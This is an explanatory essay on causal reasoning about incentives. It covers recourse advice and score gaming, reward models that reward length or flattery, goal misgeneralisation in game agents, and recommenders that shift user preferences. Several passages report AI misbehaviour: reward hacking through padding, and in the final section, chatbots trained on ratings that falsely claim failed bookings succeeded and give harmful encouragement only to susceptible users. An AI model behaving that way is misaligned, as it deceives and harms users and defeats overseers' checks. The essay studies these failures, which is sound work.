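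Even advice to change a real cause can fail for the second reason. In their example, a company predicts whether programmers are qualified. Everyone with a degree has an active GitHub profile, and 55 percent of them are qualified. Among people without a degree, only the qualified have an active profile. The company accepts everyone with a degree, since more than half are qualified, and rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

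The rejected applicants all score low on an unrecorded trait, autonomy. Getting a degree helps them, but only 18 percent become qualified. In the recorded data, they now look identical to the original graduates. If 20 percent of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice, the share of qualified people among those with a degree and an active profile falls to about 43 percent, and the retrained model rejects everyone in that group. The degree did help people become qualified, but those who followed the advice differed from earlier graduates in autonomy, which was missing from the model's data.

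König and colleagues show that advice restricted to causes remains valid if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the unrecorded influences are drawn afresh after the action, as when a patient's mood changes from day to day. The second is that they stay the same and can be recovered equally well from the features before and after the action, as in linear models with additive noise.

In all six of their experimental settings, acceptance rates held steady after retraining for people who followed improvement-focused advice. In a setting based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate for people who followed the other two kinds of advice fell by nearly 80 percent. The researchers deliberately made gaming easier than improvement, so these figures show what can happen under that condition, not how common it is.

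### Designing incentives requires causal knowledge

A lender could change its model instead of its advice, so that gaming no longer pays. Research on strategic classification studies how people adapt to a decision rule, usually by assuming that they choose the action a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x),

the benefit of the new decision minus the cost of the change. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use a causal model to work out what these responses do to the real outcome. A rule incentivises improvement if the average outcome is higher after people respond to it than before. Otherwise, by their definition, it incentivises gaming.

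Whether an applicant games the score or improves the outcome depends on the cost of each option as well as on whether the rule uses spurious features. Suppose acceptance is worth 5 to the applicant. Two dummy accounts cost 2 in total and saving costs 4, so the applicant games the score. If the lender starts checking accounts, so that each convincing dummy costs 3, the two accounts cost 6 and the applicant saves instead, even though the scorecard has not changed. Miller and colleagues show that even a rule based only on an effect of the outcome can incentivise improvement, if changing that effect together with a cause is cheaper than changing it alone.

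Their main theorem is that anyone who can reliably design such incentives can also discover causal structure. Suppose a procedure always finds a rule that improves a chosen outcome if one exists, and reports failure if none does. A researcher could find out which way an arrow runs between education and income by making income the outcome and letting people change only their education. If the procedure finds a rule, education affects income, and if it fails, income must affect education. Repeating this for each connected pair gives the direction of every arrow.

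The proof assumes that the researcher knows which pairs of variables are connected, and that changing a cause in the right way can always improve its effect on average. Observational data generally cannot determine the direction of every arrow, so the procedure needs another source of causal knowledge. Miller and colleagues conclude that designing good incentives is unlikely to succeed without causal reasoning, not that it is impossible.

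*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes several ways later researchers have obtained this knowledge. Some change the decision rule over time and observe how people respond. Others treat a published rule as an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing people's features. The paper's examples of these two approaches are limited to regression.

### A model of repeated retraining

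A preprint from July 2026 combines recourse with repeated retraining. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a lender uses a linear score with weights w and recommends the action that maximises each person's new score minus aᵀCa/κ. The matrix C contains the costs, which grow with the square of the change, and a larger κ makes all changes cheaper. The best action is

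a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹Gw,

where G adds up the direct and downstream effects of each action on the features.

In the savings example, a unit of savings adds 0.75 to the score and a dummy account adds 0.5, so Gw = (0.75, 0.5). With κ = 2 and cost coefficients of 3 and 1, the recommended changes from the formula are 0.25 more units of savings and 0.5 more dummy accounts. These changes raise the score by about 0.44 but repayment by only 0.2. Without the downstream effect, the recommended increase in savings would be 0.17.

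The lender then retrains on the changed data, people respond to the new weights, and the cycle repeats. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Avasarala and colleagues prove that, with enough data and some technical assumptions, repeated retraining gets close to a stable model if

κ < γ/(βΛ).

γ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, β how fast the loss's gradient can change, and Λ how strongly people's responses are amplified, given the difficulty of change and its causal effects. Retraining is therefore more likely to converge when change is hard and has few downstream effects.

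With estimated values of γ and β, the condition guaranteed convergence only for κ below about 10⁻⁸, which was far too cautious in practice. On a simulated loan dataset, full retraining converged quickly for small κ but did not converge at 5, 10 and 15. On records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, full retraining converged at every value tested. A model that ignored people's responses was less accurate than the stable one, and the gap grew with κ.

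In these tests, Avasarala and colleagues assumed a causal graph for the Taiwan data, estimated its effects by regression and used it to simulate how clients would respond to advice. No real client acted on any. The outcome the advice was meant to improve was itself the output of a logistic regression fitted to default records. Their theory also covers only linear predictors and assumes that the causal graph is known.

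The linear form also keeps the person's own features out of the formula for a*, so everyone receives the same recommendation and their features all shift by the same amount. If the score included an adjustable constant, ordinary least squares could absorb this shift without changing any other weight. The model therefore leaves out the process that hurt genuine account holders in the earlier example, where only some people gamed the score and so weakened the link between accounts and repayment.

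### Whether to withhold the cheap action

Suppose the applicant needs the loan this month. Two dummy accounts would secure it with half the effort of saving, but the lender mentions only saving. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, acknowledge the worry that steering people in this way is paternalistic, even when the changes seem to be in their interests. The applicant could add that accurate scores are the lender's goal, and that the applicant should decide whether an easier route is worth the risk.

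The lender's interests can conflict with those of applicants. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) presents an economic model in which being able to offer recourse can lead a decision-maker to impose a burdensome requirement on people it would otherwise have accepted outright. Miller and colleagues point out that calling something gaming often expresses a moral judgement, usually from the viewpoint of whoever runs the system.

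König and colleagues reply by separating two uses of explanations. In the 2021 paper, they recommend giving people who want to contest or audit a decision a faithful account of the model on request, even if it reveals ways to game the score. They would guarantee acceptance only for actions that also improve the outcome. In the 2022 paper, they describe guaranteeing acceptance for other actions as a binding commitment to misclassify people. Without a guarantee, someone might pay for dummy accounts and then find that the lender has retrained its model.

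Huang and Grote give a further reason for the separation. Recourse is meant to change a future decision, so it needs features that a person can alter. Contesting is meant to overturn a past decision, and often concerns features that a person cannot easily alter, such as race or age. In their example, an employer rejects Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change, but the explanation about race gives him grounds to challenge the decision. An employer that chooses which explanation to provide can mention experience and leave out race.

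Finding the second kind of fact can take many attempts. A model might still reject a person if only their race or only their sex were changed, but accept them if both were changed. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of such features. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own.

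An applicant with that kind of access could also discover that opening accounts raises the score. Giving applicants this access is a better response to the objection that the lender is being paternalistic than separating the two purposes, because the lender no longer controls what applicants can find out, only what the lender promises them. But the access also makes the score easier to game, so the lender would need to verify accounts or give them less weight. Giving them less weight could make the score less accurate, since the number of genuine accounts helps predict repayment.

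## Reward models that score the signs of quality

Applicants who learn that accounts raise their score can open more of them. Similarly, when developers train a language model to write answers that score well with a second model, called a reward model, the language model can learn to produce more of whatever raises its score. Developers use reward models where no program can check the answer, for example to make a chatbot more helpful.

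### From preferences to a score

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people, or another model, which is better. The reward model r gives each answer a number. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A lead of 1 point means that A should win 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter, so the rewards would fit the data equally well if every answer to one prompt scored 5 points higher.

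Developers can then generate N answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward (best-of-N), or use reinforcement learning to change the language model itself. The usual objective in reinforcement learning is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) sets out the best solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward.

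Suppose a long and a short answer are equally likely at first, and the long one scores 1 point more. With β = 0.5, the long answer becomes 7.4 times as likely as the short one, and with β = 0.1, about 22,000 times as likely. A reward model that scores long answers slightly higher can therefore make the language model produce them far more often.

### Why raising a sign of quality need not raise quality

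According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the causal variant, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal.

For example, suppose that quality depends only on how informative an answer is, and that

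length = informativeness + filler,

where the two parts are independent and each has variance 1. A reward model that can detect only length should give 0.5 points per unit of it. Among ordinary answers, those that are 2 units longer than average are also 1 unit better on average. Adding 2 units of filler to an answer raises its reward by 1 point too, but leaves its quality unchanged.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also uses length and informativeness as an example, and concludes that selecting for reward gives longer answers that are no better. This is true if the language model learns to add filler. But selecting among ordinary answers does tend to give better ones, because longer ordinary answers are better on average. For this reason, Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal variant for interventions.

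Intervening on a mediator can also break the link between length and quality. If informative answers are longer because they contain more examples, a language model can raise its reward by adding irrelevant examples. Improving the common cause, informativeness, can break the link too. If training made every answer equally informative, quality might rise, but any remaining differences in length would be filler, so selecting for length would no longer help.

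### Training on altered answers

Reward models pick up other signs of quality besides length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. It assumes that only the causal attributes determine quality. Its method, Crome, does not need a list of the spurious ones.

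1. A language model lists the causal attributes that matter for a question.
2. It rewrites the preferred answer to be worse on one attribute, or the rejected answer to be better on one. For instance, it changes a statement that greenhouse gases trap heat into one that they make the sky brighter. The label says that the better version wins.
3. Crome attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie, since neither answer is relevant.
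4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and Crome keeps those on which it is wrong or unsure.
5. The final reward model trains on the original and new pairs together.

For a tied pair whose rewards differ by Δ, the training loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], which is smallest when Δ is 0. The table compares Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. All three start from the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT, and the figures are the percentage of pairs each model ranks correctly.

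| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training dataset | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench, a general benchmark | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, safety questions only | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| reWordBench, with changes such as paraphrases and typos | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |

Crome did slightly worse on familiar data and much better elsewhere, as expected if the original preferences partly followed spurious features. The quality of the rewriting also matters. Srivastava and colleagues did the rewriting for these results with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench fell from 8.0 points to 3.2.

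Optimising harder against Crome still increased the success rate of attacks. In a best-of-N test with harmful prompts, the rate rose from 32.2 percent with two candidate answers to 39.4 percent with 32, compared with a rise from 32.8 to 42.1 percent with the ordinary reward model.

Both answers in each tied pair are off topic, so training on these pairs makes the reward model indifferent to spurious features only to a limited extent. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the pairs teach the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. A reward model could therefore score both answers equally in every tied pair and still prefer the longer of two relevant answers.

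The division into causal and spurious attributes is also somewhat unstable. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the language model lists format (weight 0.15) and conciseness (weight 0.1) as causal attributes. Formatting is part of the task when someone asks for a table, and conciseness is closely related to length.

### Splitting the internal representation

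*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model's architecture rather than the answers. An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers and computes the reward from that list. The paper's model, CausalRM, first encodes the list as two shorter ones, labelled causal and non-causal.

The reward depends only on the causal list, and a penalty discourages the encoder from keeping information in that list that does not help predict preferences. A second predictor learns to predict the preferred answer from the non-causal list. Training reverses this predictor's error signal before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to remove whatever made the predictions accurate. The two lists together must also be enough to reconstruct the original list, which stops the encoder from discarding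 too much.

On mathematics datasets outside the training data, CausalRM ranked 85.6 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 83.0 percent for an ordinary reward model. On new problems from the training datasets, language models trained against CausalRM answered 74.0 percent correctly, compared with 67.8 percent for those trained against the ordinary reward model and 72.5 percent for those trained with the best alternative.

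To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred mathematics answers by length and compared the average rewards. The averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03 for CausalRM, while the other reward models gave longer answers lower rewards. But answers of different lengths often come from different problems, and preference training doesn't determine the constant added to the rewards for each problem. Those constants could make the averages vary with length, or keep them flat even if the model prefers longer answers to the same problem.

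Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. To test for it, they added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of preferred training answers and 20 percent of rejected ones. At test time they added it to 30 percent of each. On familiar kinds of dialogue, this lowered CausalRM's accuracy by 1.7 points and the ordinary reward model's by 11.4.

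This is good evidence of resistance to a misleading phrase, but the phrase does not express agreement with anyone. The architecture also does not fully explain the result. When only one answer in a training pair had the opening, that answer was preferred 94 percent of the time. The opening therefore helped to predict preferences, so the training objective favored putting it in the causal list. The method separates predictive from unpredictive information, which is not the same as separating causes from non-causes. The penalty on the causal list may account for part of the resistance, since a method with a similar penalty but no second list lost only 4.0 points.

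### Rewriting an answer twice

A more direct test for length bias changes the length of one answer and compares the rewards. The rewriting usually changes other things too, as with the edits to text classifiers discussed earlier. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewriting each answer twice.

In one of their examples, a film review full of typos starts with "It" and has a reward of −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero, because the typos are corrected in both.

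For an answer y that originally has the attribute, the estimate is

r(y rewritten without it, then with it again) − r(y rewritten without it).

For an answer that lacks the attribute, the method reverses the order, and it averages the results. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is correct if the accidental changes have the same distribution in both directions of rewriting and their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's effect. As they added typos to more words in reviews that started with vowels, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of averages both moved further from zero.

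For several leading reward models, double-rewrite estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than those from plain comparisons. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly due to poor measurement. They also found that a reward model designed to correct length bias had improved less than it seemed to, and may have started penalising complexity.

Length is difficult to test with this method, however, because the estimated effect can depend on whether the original answer is long or short. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a useful fact and nothing for length. Shortening a long answer removes the fact, and lengthening it again adds only filler, so the estimated effect is zero. If the original answer is short, the rewriter might add a new fact when lengthening it and remove that fact when shortening it again, so the estimate is 2. The second estimate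 measures the effect of added content, and a researcher who wants only the effect of filler has to say so in the instructions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) takes a similar precaution when studying vagueness, by telling the rewriter to make a vague answer more precise while keeping its length about the same.

### What indifference to length would lose

A reward model can be insensitive to length in two senses. The weaker one requires the reward to stay the same when only the length changes. Yang and colleagues aim for a stronger one, in which the reward is statistically independent of spurious attributes such as length. This resembles demographic parity, since it removes every association between reward and length, including those that arise through the content.

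If length is only padding, unrelated to the content, and readers do not mind it, a reward model can meet both requirements by ignoring length. It will rank answers just as well and will not encourage filler.

The stronger requirement does have a cost when length is a by-product of thoroughness. In the earlier formula, let thoroughness replace informativeness, and suppose the reward model measures it perfectly. This model already meets the weaker requirement. To make its reward uncorrelated with length, a developer would have to subtract half the length, leaving

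reward = 0.5 × thoroughness − 0.5 × filler.

The new reward gives only half credit for thoroughness and explains only half of the variation in quality. It also gives credit for cutting filler, even though filler does not affect quality here.

Some recent reward models seem to have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer averaging 171 words, an incorrect answer averaging 184, and a correct answer expanded to an average of 477. An older reward model chose the correct answer over the incorrect one more often when the correct one was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, chose the correct answer less often when it was long. Fein and colleagues want rewards that do not depend on length when correctness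 is held fixed, but they do not aim for neutrality towards length in general. Removing a "verbosity" direction from the models' activations reduced the bias without lowering accuracy on short answers.

If the reward model measures thoroughness imprecisely, dropping length to meet even the weaker requirement would make the reward less accurate, as in the earlier regression with a noisy cause and a proxy. But keeping length lets a language model raise its reward with filler. If the measurement contains noise of variance 1, length gets a weight of 1/3, so adding 3 units of filler gains a point. A developer might therefore keep length when only ranking existing answers, but has a good reason to drop it when training a language model against the reward.

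Length can also matter to readers in itself. Someone who asks for a 50-word summary will be dissatisfied with 500 words, even if they are accurate, and a busy reader may dislike padding in any answer. In these cases length is a cause of satisfaction. If a reward model does not use length, its scores cannot reflect whether an answer followed the instruction or wasted the reader's time.

Correlations cannot show which of these cases applies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer answers in human data. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its choices were on average 7.5 percent longer than the answers it rejected. It chose the longest answer for 30.8 percent of prompts, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. Padding, thoroughness and a preference for long answers could each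 produce such figures.

Agreement with the user raises the same problem. When a user is right, a correct answer has to agree, so a reward that was independent of agreement would undervalue some correct answers. A better aim is a reward that does not depend on agreement once correctness is held fixed. Fein and colleagues found that removing a single direction did not work well for sycophancy, and they suggest that such biases are more entangled with context than length is.

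### When one correction creates another bias

Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect of penalising length during reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a leading reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments). With a penalty, the answers became shorter, but they expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

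They call this reward bias substitution, in which optimisation shifts from one spurious feature to another. The reward model may already have rewarded confidence, since all five that Fein and colleagues tested scored incorrect answers higher when they were stated directly than when the same answers were stated with uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that the penalty may have discouraged expressions of doubt directly, because they add words. In that case, confidence rose because answers became shorter, and exempting such expressions from the penalty might have avoided the problem.

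Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction to a reward model, a substitution and an overcorrection can all give the same results on a fixed set of answers, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Such a test can miss the difference because optimisation changes which answers the language model writes. The researchers recommend using the corrected reward to optimise at least two language models, then checking the new answers for length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had succeeded.

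### Agents that learn a correlated goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but pursues the wrong goal.

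The agent's success rate can make it seem to be looking for the coin when it isn't. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding obstacles better.

During training, the coin and the end of the level predicted the reward equally well, so more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished them, but varying the coin's position did. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2 percent of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed throughout the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

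In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent learned to pursue a mediator, the keys it needed to open chests. Only the chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Unlike the end of the level in CoinRun, keys did cause reward, but only while there were chests left to open.

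*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines how an agent's training history affects which goal it learns. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including some with new colours and shapes. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Object scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often for 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs.

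Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Which feature has more influence therefore seems to depend on the particular shapes, colours and training.

Brown and Young trained agents in two stages, and the agents often kept pursuing goals from the first stage after the second, even when those goals no longer earned reward. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a colour, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change what the agent finally pursued. Language models also go through several stages of training, so correcting a reward model late in training might not remove a preference for length that the language model had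 learned earlier. However, Brown and Young tested only small networks in simple mazes, not language models.

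## Real mediators that a system should not influence

The agent that collected more keys than it could use mistook a mediator for the goal. A system can also do harm when it correctly treats a mediator as a means to its goal. A recommender chooses posts to earn clicks. Those clicks depend on the user's preferences, which the posts can change. Similarly, a rater's approval of an answer depends on the rater's beliefs, which the answer can change.

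Tests for spurious features will not detect this problem. Changing a user's preferences changes what they click on, so preferences pass any test of being a cause. The clicks are also real, so the recommender is not exploiting a faulty measurement. The objection is that it gets those clicks by changing the user's preferences.

### Influence diagrams and control incentives

Developers can look for such mediators before they train a system. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph that also marks the system's decision and its utility, the quantity it learns to maximise. Adapted slightly, their recommender example has these arrows:

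- posts → clicks
- posts → later preferences → clicks
- original preferences → later preferences
- original preferences → the recommender's model of the user → posts

The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its decision could change the utility by changing X alone. Let U be the utility under an optimal policy, and let U(X(d)) be the utility if X took the value that decision d would give it, while the actual decision kept its other effects. The incentive exists if, whichever optimal policy the system follows, some d gives

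E[U(X(d))] ≠ E[U],

where both averages take account of what the system has observed. The difference between them is a natural indirect effect.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. A user's later preferences lie on such a path, but their original preferences do not. No post can change the tastes a user started with, even if the recommender would get more clicks from a user with different ones.

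The criterion needs only the arrows, so developers can apply it without measuring any effects. For the same reason, it shows only that an incentive is possible, not that a particular system has one or how strong it is. It also flags clicks, which the recommender is supposed to influence, so someone still has to decide which flagged variables the system should leave alone.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the path through later preferences by rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's preferences then does not increase the reward. The model has to predict what the user would have clicked on with their original preferences. If it learned from people after earlier posts had changed their tastes, its predictions would include the effect of those posts.

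### Holding the mediator at a baseline

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this idea. They call a variable delicate if designers cannot easily specify a good reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical for a designer to rank them. A path-specific objective gives the system credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate variable Z:

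score(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))].

Here a is the action under consideration, ā is a baseline action, and Z(ā) is the value Z would have after the baseline action. This score equals the natural direct effect of choosing a instead of ā, plus a constant.

Suppose a neutral post earns 5 clicks now and 5 later. A polarising post earns 4 now, but it changes the user's preferences so that later posts earn 8. The baseline is to show the neutral post.

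| Post | Clicks now | Clicks later | Ordinary total | Later clicks with baseline preferences | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Polarising | 4 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 9 |

The polarising post gets 1 fewer click than the neutral post now but gains 3 through changed preferences, so the ordinary objective scores it 2 clicks higher. The path-specific objective ignores that gain, so it scores the neutral post 1 click higher.

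A system trained this way can still respond when the delicate variable changes for other reasons. In a toy example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 point by a long one, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent learns to push the person into the river. If the objective holds the person's position fixed, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. But if a random action knocks the person into the river, the agent takes the short path.

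### Choosing the baseline

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the baseline. Designers can simulate what a trusted policy would have done, forecast how the variable usually develops, or freeze it at its current value. The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose a company must choose between a neutral feed and a polarising feed, and will show the one it chooses for two periods. Unpolarised users click on 5 posts per period in the neutral feed or 4 in the polarising feed. Users who have already seen the polarising feed click on 3 posts per period in the neutral feed or 8 in the polarising feed.

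| Preferences in the second period | Neutral feed | Polarising feed |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever each feed produces (ordinary objective) | 10 | 12 |
| As they would be after the neutral feed | 10 | 8 |
| As they would be after the polarising feed | 8 | 12 |

A company that used its existing, polarising recommender as the baseline would therefore keep rewarding polarising posts, even though the system had no incentive to polarise anyone.

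Freezing preferences has a different drawback. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants at the start and then maximises it. If the user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even though the user might later have questioned them.

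Even with a good baseline, the objective removes only the incentive to influence the delicate variable. Suppose a sensational post earns 6 clicks now but disillusions users, who then click only twice later. Under the ordinary objective the post scores 8, and the system avoids it. Under the path-specific objective it scores 6 + 5 = 11, and the system prefers it to the neutral post. Ignoring the path through preferences removes the penalty for damaging them along with the reward for exploiting them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

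The method also needs a causal model. For effects that unfold over several steps, experiments alone generally cannot identify the score, because it combines the results of one action with the preferences that a different action would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues instead compute it in simulation, which requires designers to know how posts affect preferences and to measure at least some of those preferences.

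### Experiments on recommenders

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users grew more interested in the topics they saw. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to build loyalty. Over 100 runs, all three kinds of baseline slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, and none meaningfully reduced accuracy or changed how loyalty developed. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics repeatedly.

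An alternative is to penalise the shift itself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose choices were easier to predict if they had certain preferences, so the recommender had an incentive to shift users towards those preferences. The researchers scored the recommendations by how engaging users found them, by the users' initial preferences, and by the preferences the users would have developed with a random recommender. The table shows totals averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

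| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises the sum of all three scores over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender had the highest engagement, but its users ended up with content that they would originally have disliked slightly. The third had about 30 percent less engagement. It scored higher in the last two columns partly because it trained on those measures. A similar recommender did almost as well when it trained on a model of the users learned from their past clicks. This result is more informative, because a real company cannot observe preferences directly and would need such a model. But the researchers built the simulation so that shifting preferences would increase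 engagement, so it provides little evidence about how often real recommenders shift them.

Experiments with people show that rankings can affect attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) recruited 9,386 social media users and compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own. The alternatives reduced polarisation and also affected users' experiences and the time they spent on the platforms. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining personalisation with rewards for engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. A recommender could produce either result without having learned to change people's views to earn clicks later.

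Clicks alone are weak evidence of such a strategy. In a field experiment on a video platform, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found that a temporary campaign raised engagement even after it ended. The paper argues that the recommender learned more about users' existing tastes from their responses, and it uses further analyses to separate this explanation from the possibility that the videos changed what users wanted, as advertising does. The rise from 5 to 8 in the clicks example could have either cause, and most designers would want to keep the gain if it came from knowing users better.

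Users may also respond to being influenced. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that people who know content affects them can limit the shift in their opinions by consuming less of it. A causal model that treats users as passive would overestimate how much a feed can change these users' opinions.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

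A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings is in much the same position as a recommender. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings, two of which have clear mediators:

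- **Booking.** The user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure, so the rating depends on what the user believes happened. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead.

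Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had behaved well almost all the time outside the advice setting. In a therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 percent of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

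Blocking one way of getting a good rating sometimes led the chatbot to use another. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, for instance by mentioning bad weather in New York. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training data.

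These users were language models, and Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also used simulated audiences, and found that training models to win them over raised social media engagement by 7.5 percent and disinformation by 188.6 percent. Both studies show what training can produce if an audience rewards it, but not how many real people would reward it.

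Evidence from real users is less dramatic. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions and testing two versions on at least a million prompts each. These reactions rose by 9.7 percent with moderate training and 28 percent with aggressive training, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version also began ending conversations unnecessarily. The test did not measure whether users' beliefs or preferences had changed.

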